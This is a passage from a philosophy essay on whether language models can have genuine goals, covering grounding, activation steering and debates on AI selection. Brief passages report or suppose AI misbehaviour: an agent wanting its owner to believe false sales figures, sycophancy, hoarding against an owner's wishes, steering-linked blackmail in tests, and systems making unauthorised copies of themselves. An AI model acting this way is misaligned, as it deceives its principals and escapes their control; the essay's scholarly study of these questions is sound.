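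The Everest example shows why someone might prefer this conclusion. Suppose most of the judges wrongly believe that water boils at 100°C everywhere. They will prefer the false answer about Everest, and training will strengthen the states that produce it. Whenever the judges' beliefs differ from the facts, training adjusts the weights to fit the beliefs. By contrast, a toad that snaps at a plastic pellet gets no meal, even if everyone believes the pellet is food.

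Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the judges are usually right. A state that tracks the boiling point earns approval because the judges' beliefs track it too, so the boiling point is part of the explanation of why the state survived. We must then decide which link in this causal chain determines the state's content. The same choice arises with toads, where the state could represent flies, which feed the toad, or small, dark, moving objects, which trigger the state. A critic who chooses the nearer link for the model needs a principle that also gives a sensible answer about toads.

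The same question arises for schoolchildren. Suppose a teacher believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and marks "Sydney" as correct. A pupil who has learned nearly all his geography from her now believes it too. He has a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about his teacher, even though he learned it through her approval. If feedback from people could only produce representations of their beliefs, most schooling would teach children about their teachers' beliefs rather than about the world. The critic may answer that the pupil has other ways to learn about the world, but then the objection is that the model has so little else to learn from, rather than that its feedback comes from people.

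Even if the conference paper is right, a fine-tuned model could still have goals about part of the world beyond text, namely what people believe. The sales agent might be unable to want higher sales but able to want its owner to *believe* that sales were higher. Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint describes the later stage of training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear, and this goal would fit that description fairly well.

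### A link to the world that belongs to somebody else

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is a real selection process, then asks what standard it selects against. For a frog, the standard is the world itself, because a frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry. The frog lives or dies by its own internal state, whereas a language model is selected by a human rater's judgment. A rater who knows what fire is judges a sentence about fire, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the rater's.

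He also accepts that a model's internal states can mirror the structure of the world, but he compares them to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that a match in structure isn't enough by itself for representation, but treats it as an open empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent the world.

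Cojocariu illustrates his view with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth, so "heavy" and "light" gradually change meaning for the settlers. "Outside" comes to suggest death in a near vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its associations will change only after the settlers write new text and someone trains it on that text.

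The example shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states are about nothing. A map of Earth is still a map of Earth when someone takes it to Mars. The advice to step outside is dangerous because it is suited to Earth, and someone on Earth who had never thought about Mars might give the same advice in a letter. The example also assumes that the model can rely only on its training. A model that could read the base's pressure gauge, or whose instructions mentioned Mars, might adjust immediately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this kind of learning from context can sometimes create new functions. Cojocariu thinks such learning is even more clearly confined to language than training is.

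He also objects that a fly controls the frog's detector in real time: if you remove the fly, the detector stops firing. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's state about fire, but no fire controls that state now. Real-time control is a reasonable requirement for a detector but a strange one for a desire. Ben's wish for a win is about something that hasn't happened yet, and the wish may well fade once it does. Someone in Ohio can want to see the pyramids even if they aren't affecting her at the time.

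Cojocariu's deeper claim is that human words attach to a connection with the world that people already have. A child has stroked, chased and been scratched by cats before she learns the word "cat". He calls this connection basic grounding and thinks that all animals have it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a doubt about using this against machines, which is that the human way of referring to things may be only one way. Models don't see Paris or touch apples, so they would fail to refer if reference required the kind of involvement with the world that humans have, but it may not.

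### Do people borrow their desires too?

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the related objection that language models are "stochastic parrots" which only recombine patterns in text. They argue that this overgeneralises, because human cognition also involves much pattern recognition and statistical learning, yet we don't deny that humans understand things. As it stands, the reply doesn't fully address the critic's complaint, which is that a model learned only from patterns *in text*, and no human has ever learned that way.

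A stronger version of the reply starts from how much people learn at second hand. Suppose Marta wants no lead in her drinking water. She can't see or taste it, and knows about it only from a leaflet. If her wish comes true, she will find out from a laboratory's letter. Her connection with lead in water runs almost entirely through other people's words, but she still wants to avoid the lead itself.

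Grindrod says that a model's indirect links to things are no different from many of the links between people and what they talk about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* cites Saul Kripke's observation that a person can refer to Einstein even if their only belief about him is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. The speaker relies on other people to connect the name with the man.

People also learn what to want from other people's approval. A boy may join a choir because his grandmother beams at him when he sings, and years later he wants the choir to do well for its own sake. Her approval explains how he came to have this desire, but the desire is his own, and it is about the choir. We don't usually call a goal borrowed merely because someone else's approval shaped it. If we did, many of our most settled desires would count as borrowed.

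The best answer to the overgeneralisation reply is that human learning builds on faculties that natural selection had already shaped for dealing with the world. Cojocariu gives the example of a child who learns the word "hot" by being burned, which works because she could already feel pain. Marta understands the leaflet because she has drunk water and been ill. Similarly, a grandmother's approving smile can change what a boy wants only if he already cares about her approval, and children plausibly evolved to care. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony and instruments, but concede that a model's *complete* dependence on such sources is a "substantial difference" from the biological case.

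This difference is real, so examples of second-hand learning don't establish a double standard by themselves. But the critic still has to say which part of the human background is necessary. Learning from a painful burn isn't. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their parents have to teach them about stoves through warnings and praise. When such a child later wants to keep her hand off the hot plate, her desire is about the hot plate and not about her parents' opinions.

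The critic can point out that she still has eyes, a sense of touch, hunger and memory, all of which evolved to help animals cope with their surroundings. This is a good answer, but like Millikan's account of Ben's wish, it requires a selection history only for the faculties that produced the desire. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes teleosemantics in general the same way.

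A critic who gives this answer about the child must let a model meet the requirement in the same way. The critic then has to ask whether training selected the network's general capacities for dealing with the world or only for dealing with text.

Whether training meets the requirement will then vary from model to model. Suppose developers reward a model when its program runs correctly, or when a robot arm under its control picks up the right cup. If software or a sensor checks the result, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's belief about whether the model succeeded. Adding a robot isn't enough by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot but never learns from the robot's successes or failures. They think the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By contrast, developers now train some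 models on images, arm movements and the results of those movements, so what happens in the world affects which internal states training preserves.

Cojocariu would probably reject these models too. He thinks grounding requires successive encounters, from a particular place, that matter to the creature having them. Training on large batches of data in parallel doesn't provide this, even if the data come from a camera. This requirement is still about the past, but it is for a history of experience, which standard teleosemantics doesn't require. Natural selection can give a frog's detector its function whether or not anything has ever mattered to a frog. If experience is what counts, the critic's real objection is that models have no experiences, and the argument about selection is unnecessary.

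### Goals that come from instructions

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein consider agents that write and test software over many steps. They find it natural to describe these agents as having plans and desires, but give reasons for caution. A user's prompt sets the agent's objectives, so the desires we attribute to it are "parasitic on explicit instructions". Each session begins without memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences with no clear order of priority.

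The first of these reasons would be a poor one if we applied it to people. Suppose the shop's owner goes on holiday and leaves a temporary manager in charge, with the monthly sales target on a sticky note. The manager didn't choose the target and will have forgotten it by her next job. But she spends the month trying to reach it, and if somebody asked what she was trying to do, the right answer would be the target on the note.

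One could say that the manager pursues her target because of desires of her own, such as wanting to be paid, whereas the agent has no further desire behind its target. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain why models in general behave so differently in different conversations. Whether this agent has such a goal depends on how it is organised. Lacking one may be a reason to say that it has no desires, but getting its target from somebody else is not.

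### Functions from designers and users

If it is so hard to decide what training selected for, perhaps we should stop asking. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, proposes to replace training history with the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use AI systems. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content.) The proposal has two parts:

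- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

A chatbot deployed by a company to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting words. An internal state that helps it answer by carrying information about grapefruit has the function of carrying that information. The dispute over whether such states are about text or the world no longer matters, because users want to know about grapefruit rather than about text that mentions it.

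The obvious difficulty is that nobody designed the internal states. Engineers set up the training and learn only afterwards, if at all, what it produced. According to the abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates is the minerals' function because it contributes to that purpose.

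This is a good reply to Hurshman. People often intend a whole to work without knowing how its parts do it, as when a cook wants bread to rise without having heard of carbon dioxide. The proposal also allows for error, unlike Cummins's account of functions. Suppose the owner deploys the sales agent to manage stock, and one of its internal states normally carries information about how many umbrellas are left. If the state indicates forty when there are four, it has failed to make its contribution and misrepresented the stock. We can say this without knowing how the agent was trained. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière's Swamp LLM would presumably acquire functions once somebody put it to work.

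The abstract's main reason for preferring deployment functions is that they suit interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model performs its present tasks or predict when it will fail, and care less about what training rewarded.

However, this would be a third standard for content, alongside present dispositions and a history of selection, and nobody applies it to people. Some parents have conceived a child partly so that an older sibling would have a matching donor. Their purpose doesn't determine what the child wants, and if she grows up wanting to be a drummer, she isn't malfunctioning. The abstract's justification is that AI systems are artifacts, not organisms. A defender could add that the child has functions from evolution and doesn't need any from her parents. But a trained network may also get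 functions from its training, so we need a reason to give the users' purposes priority.

Usefulness to researchers isn't a strong enough reason where goals are concerned. A casino might hire a psychologist to find out which mental states keep gamblers at the slot machines. Her explanations could be excellent, and all of them might describe how those states contribute to the casino's income, but it wouldn't follow that the gamblers want the casino to make money.

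There may still be good grounds for a separate theory of content for machines. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike ours and need a fundamentally different theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take this seriously in their 2026 summary, but suggest that any such theory should still do what makes talk of representation useful, including distinguishing content from mere correlation, explaining error and predicting what happens when researchers intervene on a state. A theory that did this for machines could differ from our theory of human content without being unfair.

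Deployment functions can fill much of this role for representation, but they are less suitable for goals. Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether a model's states could be about the world independently of how people interpret them, and content that depends on users' purposes isn't independent in that sense. An Aristotelian critic could accept the whole proposal, since a bed also gets its purpose from what people use it for. The proposal also has trouble with goals that nobody intended. If the sales agent began hoarding umbrellas against its owner's wishes, hoarding wouldn't be among its deployment functions. Under the theory, the hoarding could only be a failure to manage stock, even though a human manager who hoarded umbrellas might be doing exactly what she wanted.

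## Desires caused by drugs or electrodes, and dispositions caused by editing a network

A manager who hoards umbrellas presumably came to want them in some ordinary way, perhaps after running out one wet autumn. Other people acquire desires from a drug or an electrode. Similarly, researchers can change what a trained network tends to do by altering its internal activity while it runs, with no further training. In both cases a motivation, or something like one, appears without the usual history. None of the medical or AI papers compares patients with networks, so the comparison rests only on the argument made here.

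### Gambling and buying on dopamine agonists

In Parkinson's disease, brain cells that produce dopamine die. Dopamine helps control movement and drives feelings of reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. These drugs can greatly reduce a patient's tremor, but some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

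The largest survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease covered 3,090 treated patients. According to a German neurology guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, 14 per cent of them had a disorder, and a third of those affected had more than one. Among patients on dopamine agonists the figure was about 17 per cent. The disease alone doesn't seem to cause these disorders. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 untreated patients with 143 healthy people. It found gambling symptoms in 1.2 per cent of the patients and 0.7 per cent of the healthy people, and compulsive buying in 3.0 and 2.1 per cent.

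A one-time survey misses people whose disorder has passed or hasn't started. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a French study with yearly interviews, 52 per cent of 260 agonist users who began without a disorder later developed one.

Carter and Hall, in *Parkinson's medication blamed for sexual offences*, give further reasons to blame the drug. The behaviour usually starts after a patient begins treatment or takes a much larger dose, and typically stops when treatment ends. People who take agonists for other conditions are also at high risk. But the drug isn't the whole explanation, because many patients never develop a disorder, and a personal or family history of addiction makes one more likely.

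In *'My husband stole £600k for sex and antiques'*, Titheradge and Burns describe Andrew, an English solicitor who took the dopamine agonist pramipexole. He had always loved history, and on the drug he began compulsively buying antique pens, pottery and cricket memorabilia, spending £85,000 on eBay in six months. Before taking it, he had used sex-chat sites about once a week. In the year after he started, he made nearly 500 payments to them. He took the money from 13 clients, most of them over 80.

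Doctors describe such states as desires. Toś, Grażyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease*, write that patients feel "a strong, pressing desire" for activities such as gambling and buying. Most theories of desire also count these states as desires. Andrew was disposed to do whatever he thought would get him the pens, which is enough for the action-based theory. *Parkinson's Disease*, a paper on impulsivity in these patients, adds that people with such disorders usually feel pleasure, gratification or relief when they give in, which fits the pleasure-based theory. Someone who thinks that desire involves seeing something good in its object might make an exception for a patient who sees nothing good in gambling but gambles anyway. That exception would depend on how the patient sees gambling, so it would apply equally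 to a gambler who had never taken the medication.

### A taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps process reward. Over the next six months his obsessions faded. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones. Then he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without ever tiring of it. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

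Mantione and colleagues argue that the patient had not developed a new obsession, because no anxiety preceded his listening, he enjoyed it, and he felt no discomfort if something prevented it. They are less sure what caused the preference, and a single case can't settle the question. The accumbens may be able to encode a musical preference without any previous experience of that kind of music. The current may instead have changed how a wider network in his brain handled rhythm and tone. Or the music may have suited the confident man he had become, who had started calling himself "Mr. B. II" and felt like the hero of a film while he listened. This last explanation would give his taste a fairly ordinary history, but it also has to account for why the taste disappeared as soon as the current stopped.

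Mr B.'s past was practically the same just before and just after the battery failed, yet his preference changed. A philosopher who requires a history can accept this, since she may also require a suitable present state. But she can't say that a difference in history explains why he wanted to hear Cash before the failure and the Stones after it.

### Whether a desire exists and whether it is one's own

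A smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. She may feel that the craving isn't really part of her, but she wouldn't need to resist a craving she didn't have. Whether a desire is authentic, meaning truly one's own, is therefore a separate question from whether someone has it.

Patients disagree about whether desires caused by a drug are authentically their own, and a patient's view can change. Carter and Hall mention two men who committed sexual offences while taking Parkinson's medication. Both disowned what they had done and blamed the drug. Another patient, whose new sexual interests distressed his wife, said he had always had them and that the drug had freed him to act on them. After a change of medication, he lost interest, regretted his behaviour and blamed the drug too.

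Approval seems to affect these judgements. Ilina Singh and colleagues interviewed adolescents who took Ritalin, which also increases dopamine activity, and their parents. According to Carter and Hall, these families often blamed a child's bad behaviour on a missed dose but were more likely to credit sporting success to the child. In Parkinson's patients, mild drug-induced drives can accompany greater creativity or productivity, and patients may welcome them. If people mainly disown the desires they dislike, then disowning a desire is poor evidence of where it came from and no evidence that the person never had it.

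Courts have disagreed about who should bear the blame. In Tasmania, a judge gave one of the two offenders a suspended sentence, on the grounds that the drug had caused his behaviour and he was unlikely to offend again. Andrew's judge also believed that the drug was the cause, but jailed him for four years because he had still been able to run his practice and should have sought help. BIICL's *Cour d'appel de Rennes, 28 November 2012* describes a French case that went against the manufacturer of the agonist Requip. The drug's leaflet hadn't mentioned these effects, and the court awarded a patient compensation that included his gambling losses. The courts' reasoning about cause and blame would be odd if the patients had never wanted to gamble or spend, although none of the courts had to rule on what a desire is.

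### What an etiological theory can say about the patients

A theory that required each desire to arise in the normal way would imply that Andrew didn't want the pens and that Mr B. didn't want to hear "Ring of Fire". That is about as hard to believe as the claim that a hockey fan doesn't want his team to win.

Ruth Millikan's theory is more permissive, since a desire can have a derived proper function as long as the mechanism behind it worked in roughly its normal way. Andrew's desire may just meet this condition. *Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson's disease* (Béreau, Krack and colleagues, 2019) traces the disorders to an oversensitive mesocorticolimbic pathway, a brain circuit involved in motivation and reward. The drug thus acts on the system that produces ordinary desires. Presumably a patient finds a purchase more rewarding than he otherwise would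 and comes to want another in much the usual way, but too strongly.

Mr B.'s case is harder to explain this way, since brains don't normally form musical tastes while receiving 185 electrical pulses a second. The theorist can reply that his state belongs to a type, desire, whose earlier members helped people get what they wanted. An unusual cause on this occasion doesn't change the type, just as damage to a pineal gland doesn't change the type of organ it is, and so doesn't remove its function. Mr B.'s desire is about Cash's music for the ordinary reason that he heard the songs and learned to recognise them, so the electrode didn't have to supply the desire's content.

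This is a good reply, and it explains why Mr B. differs from Swampman, the chance duplicate with no past. Mr B. has one abnormally caused state in a brain that otherwise has a full history. But the reply weakens the history requirement, which now applies only to the type and lets the individual desire arise by almost any route. The theorist also has to say what makes a state belong to the type. If it belongs because it guides choices and combines with beliefs as desires do, then a large part of the theory concerns how the state works now.

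Patrick Butlin's condition that desires come from processes that tend to make them coherent also needs to be applied carefully. If every desire had to come from such a process, Andrew's urge to buy antiques would not count as a desire, because it wrecked nearly everything else he cared about. The condition is more believable if it applies to the person as a whole, since most of Andrew's desires did fit together.

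### Adding a direction to a network's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a second list, the steering vector, to the first:

> h′ = h + αv

Here h is the network's state at some layer, v is the steering vector, α sets how strongly v is applied, and h′ is the state that the remaining layers receive. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) explains that steering does not change the weights.

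A common way to find v is to run the network on two contrasting sets of examples and subtract the average state for one set from the average state for the other. Suppose the state had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for cheerful stories and (1, 1) for gloomy ones. Then v would be (2, 0). With α at 0.5, adding αv would change a state of (4, 2) to (5, 2), which is further in the cheerful direction.

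The best-known early demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put it online for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had strengthened a feature inside the model, a combination of neurons that became active at any mention or picture of the bridge. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Nobody had instructed it to do this or trained it on extra text about bridges.

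Researchers have since steered much more than topics. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours, from punctuation to personality traits and deception. As its title suggests, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links steering to broadly harmful behaviour.

The closest parallel to Mr B. comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on the stories to make a vector for each emotion. They also asked it to choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and used its choices to rate each activity with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people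 of their savings scored 583.

Sofroniew and colleagues next steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the usual chess formula, a player with a 212-point lead wins about 77 per cent of the time. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion had matched the model's preferences before steering. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

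### Can the edited network use the same reply?

The defence of Mr B. had one part about content and another about motivation, and the part about content can also be made for Golden Gate Claude. Training plausibly preserved the bridge feature because it carried information about the bridge, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires. If so, the feature keeps that function when an engineer turns it up in an unrelated conversation, just as the damaged gland keeps its function.

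The part about motivation is harder to apply to Golden Gate Claude, because the bridge feature doesn't obviously belong to a type of state whose function is to bring something about. A person with an advertising jingle stuck in her head can think about the product all day without wanting to buy it, and Golden Gate Claude may be more like her than like Mr B.

The emotion vectors are better candidates, since they affect which option the model picks. Sofroniew and colleagues trace them to pre-training, where representing a character's feelings helps the model predict what the character will do. They add that later training may have adapted these states to guide the Assistant, the character the model plays for its users. If it did, the states have something like the function of a human motivation, and steering triggers them abnormally, as the electrode does in Mr B. If it didn't, their function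 may only be to help depict other people's motives, just as a crime novelist needs to understand greed to portray it but needn't be greedy. An etiological theorist would therefore need to know how this model was trained.

Another difficulty is that training did not produce v directly. Researchers calculated it from activations that training produced, and an average difference between two sets of examples may not match any state that the network enters by itself. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it is unclear exactly why steering works. The paper builds on the idea that, under certain conditions, a steering vector corresponds to the odds the network has learned to assign to a concept. Steering would then make the network proceed as if the concept were more likely to apply. There is good reason to say that a vector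 like that comes from training, unlike a random list of numbers.

The strength of the steering also matters. In an exploratory test in *Identity as Attractor* (2026), stronger steering didn't always have more effect, apparently because it overshot the target. But an unnatural dose can't by itself disqualify the network from having goals. Béreau and colleagues describe the dopamine that patients receive as non-physiological, meaning that a healthy body wouldn't supply it in that way, and the patients still have desires. In both cases the intervention works through a system that has its own history. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a steering vector's effect depends on the network's existing state and on what the later layers do with the vector, and those layers remain as training left them.

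A critic who accepts that Mr B. wanted to hear Johnny Cash therefore can't dismiss a steered network's disposition merely because an engineer caused it. Nor can the critic dismiss it because it disappears when the engineer stops adding v, since Mr B.'s taste disappeared when the battery ran down. The preference may not really be Claude's own, but that isn't enough to dismiss it either, because Andrew could have said the same about his interest in antiques.

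### Shifted outputs or a pursued end

A better objection is that steering may shift a network's outputs without giving it an end that it pursues by whatever means are available. Andrew used what he knew to act on his urges. He found the money, placed the bids and kept his practice going in the meantime. Mr B. went looking for more of Cash's songs and discovered that he liked the recordings of the 1970s and 1980s best. Researchers can steer a model into writing in capital letters, but nobody would conclude that it wants capital letters and would look for another way to produce them if the usual one were blocked.

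Much of the evidence fits this suspicion. The changes in Elo ratings came from comparing how strongly the model favoured "A" or "B" as its next word, so the model never had to do anything to get what it preferred. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) addresses a more general gap. Researchers have calibrated steering almost entirely on single chat replies, and they disagree about how well it carries over to agents that use tools. *Identity as Attractor* tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, behave like a persistent agent. Steering reproduced some signs of this, but the proactivity score stayed at zero. The test used only five prompts and scored the answers by keywords, so it could easily have missed something. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites an earlier finding that a vector which works on some inputs can fail or have the opposite effect on others.

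There is also evidence that steering can affect behaviour over many steps. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports on an agent that had to pick up an object and heat it. The agent took 33 steps without steering and 14 with a vector that strengthened early planning. Another vector made it search more and suppressed its tendency to stop too soon. These vectors changed how flexibly and persistently the agent worked, but its goal came from the task.

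Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with emotion vectors affects how often it resorts to blackmail in tests. Blackmail takes some organisation, since the blackmailer has to find a secret, choose a victim and make a threat. Here too, steering may have given the model a new goal, or only made it more willing to use blackmail for a goal it already had.

Steering might create a goal more directly if it acted on a plan. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) argues that models represent their future behaviour separately, and that these representations are a more natural target for steering. It also discusses Hanna and Ameisen's work on "latent planning", in which an internal state influences both a later word and the words needed to lead up to it. For example, a model completing a rhyming couplet may settle on "rabbit" early and then write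 a line that can end with it. If researchers changed that state to "habit", the whole line should change to suit the new ending. The model would then be adapting its means to a goal that somebody had inserted, though only for one line of verse.

A larger test could build on *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studied unsteered agents that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. The study trained a decoder to read an agent's next ten moves from its activations all at once, so that the decoder couldn't compute the route itself step by step. Researchers could steer such an agent towards a different square without changing its instructions, then put a wall across the direct route. If the agent went round the wall to the new square, and the decoder found that route in its activations, the edit would have given it a goal. An agent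 that kept walking into the wall would have acquired only a habit of moving in one direction.

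## The claim that machines want nothing much because they did not evolve

Suppose the steered agent did walk round the wall to its new square. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry would probably say that it had a goal only in the sense that a chess program has one. In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), he answers "nothing much". He argues that animals have drives because natural selection built them in, and that it has built nothing into a language model.

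The essay is part of a safety dispute over whether advanced AI will turn selfish and try to seize power. Nobody in that dispute set out to define what a goal is. But it is easy to move from arguing about what machines are likely to want to arguing about whether they can want anything, which requires different premises.

### Breeders and blind selection

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems are already undergoing natural selection and that it will make them selfish. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

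- The individuals in a population vary.
- Some variants survive and reproduce better than others.
- Offspring tend to inherit what made their parents succeed or fail.

AI seems to meet all three conditions for natural selection. There are many models, later versions descend from earlier ones, and companies keep the ones that sell. Natural selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves at the expense of others, so Hendrycks expects it to favour AIs that do the same.

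In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether a small change in an individual makes only a small difference to its success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. An empire that absorbs its neighbours is a marginal case, because it competes and grows but has no offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

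AI development is also some way from the typical case. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes. But Boudry and Friederich care most about direction, meaning that people choose which changes to try and, more importantly, which to keep. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as natural selection among wolves.

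Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have made most dogs gentle, partly by killing the ones that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, and they have reason to reject any that deceive them or grab power. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred some dogs for fighting.

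Boudry and Friederich don't think commercial competition undermines this argument. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and that its makers understand it less well, but point out that farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

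This is a persuasive answer to Hendrycks as long as developers can tell which systems have the unwanted traits, but it doesn't show that machines lack goals. Domestication changed what dogs want without stopping them from wanting things. A border collie with no sheep may try to herd children, and nobody thinks its urge to herd is less real because shepherds bred it for their own convenience. Heylighen complained that AI training keeps what is useful to other people, and Darwin had already drawn the same contrast between breeders and nature. The collie example suggests that selection for usefulness to others can produce a real goal. If the analogy with dogs holds, we should expect AI systems to want to be helpful.

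A critic could reply that dog breeders started with wolves, which already wanted many things, whereas AI developers start with random numbers. The objection would then be that the machine has no ancestor that wanted anything, regardless of who did the selecting.

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper, seems to rely on wild ancestry. He recalls the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which breeders have made so willing to be eaten that it comes to the table and recommends cuts of itself. He describes it as a sentient agent whose goals and desires "presumably evolved through blind natural selection" before domestication reshaped them. He therefore accepts as genuine a goal that breeders installed, even though it benefits only the diners and leads to the cow's death. He doesn't discuss an identical cow built by engineers, with no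 wild ancestors. If that cow would also want to be eaten, then wanting something doesn't require evolution. If it wouldn't, Boudry has to accept the same conclusion about it that Papineau accepts about Swampman.

### The exchange about evolvable AI

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a warning titled *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction but disagree with them about how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to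 escaping it.

The paper's main objection to the comparison with farm animals concerns the traits that people select. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect anyone's ability to control them. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, and people control cows through superior intelligence. Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect control favours whatever can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

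Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which *PNAS* later published in condensed form as a commentary. He examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the paper presents as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems used as tests, so an agent has "offspring" by meeting a human standard. In an older experiment called Tierra, by contrast, small programs competed for memory and processing time without anyone setting a standard, and parasites evolved among them.

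On intelligence, Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The example is weak because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, a chess program has no idea what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world, so it can't plan an escape however well it plays. The worry is about systems that do understand their situation, and Boudry and Friederich say in the same paper that developers will have strong incentives to build them.

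Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, mostly give reasons for caution. People can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives a system leverage over people that it could use to copy itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

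So far, neither side needs a theory of goals. The HUN-REN Centre's summary mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself, and Boudry agrees that a virus can do plenty of harm without wanting to. Both sides use the history of selection to predict behaviour, which is reasonable. In his answer to the *PNAS* reply, however, Boudry makes a claim about what goals are.

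### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry thinks that the whole debate turns on an accident of language, because we use one word for two very different things:

- The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that are "non-negotiable" and stay the same in every context. They belong to a creature with a unified sense of who it is and a strong urge to stay alive.
- The programmed goals of digital systems are short-sighted, narrow targets that depend on context and involve no notion of self and no desire to survive.

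Hunger more or less fits the first description and a satnav's destination fits the second, but a lot of what people want fits neither.

Suppose Harold collects stamps from countries that no longer exist. His goal is very narrow. It is negotiable, since he would sell the collection to pay for his wife's operation. It also depends on context, since he started collecting only when an uncle left him an album. It does nothing to keep him alive, and it is unlikely to have improved his chances of reproducing.

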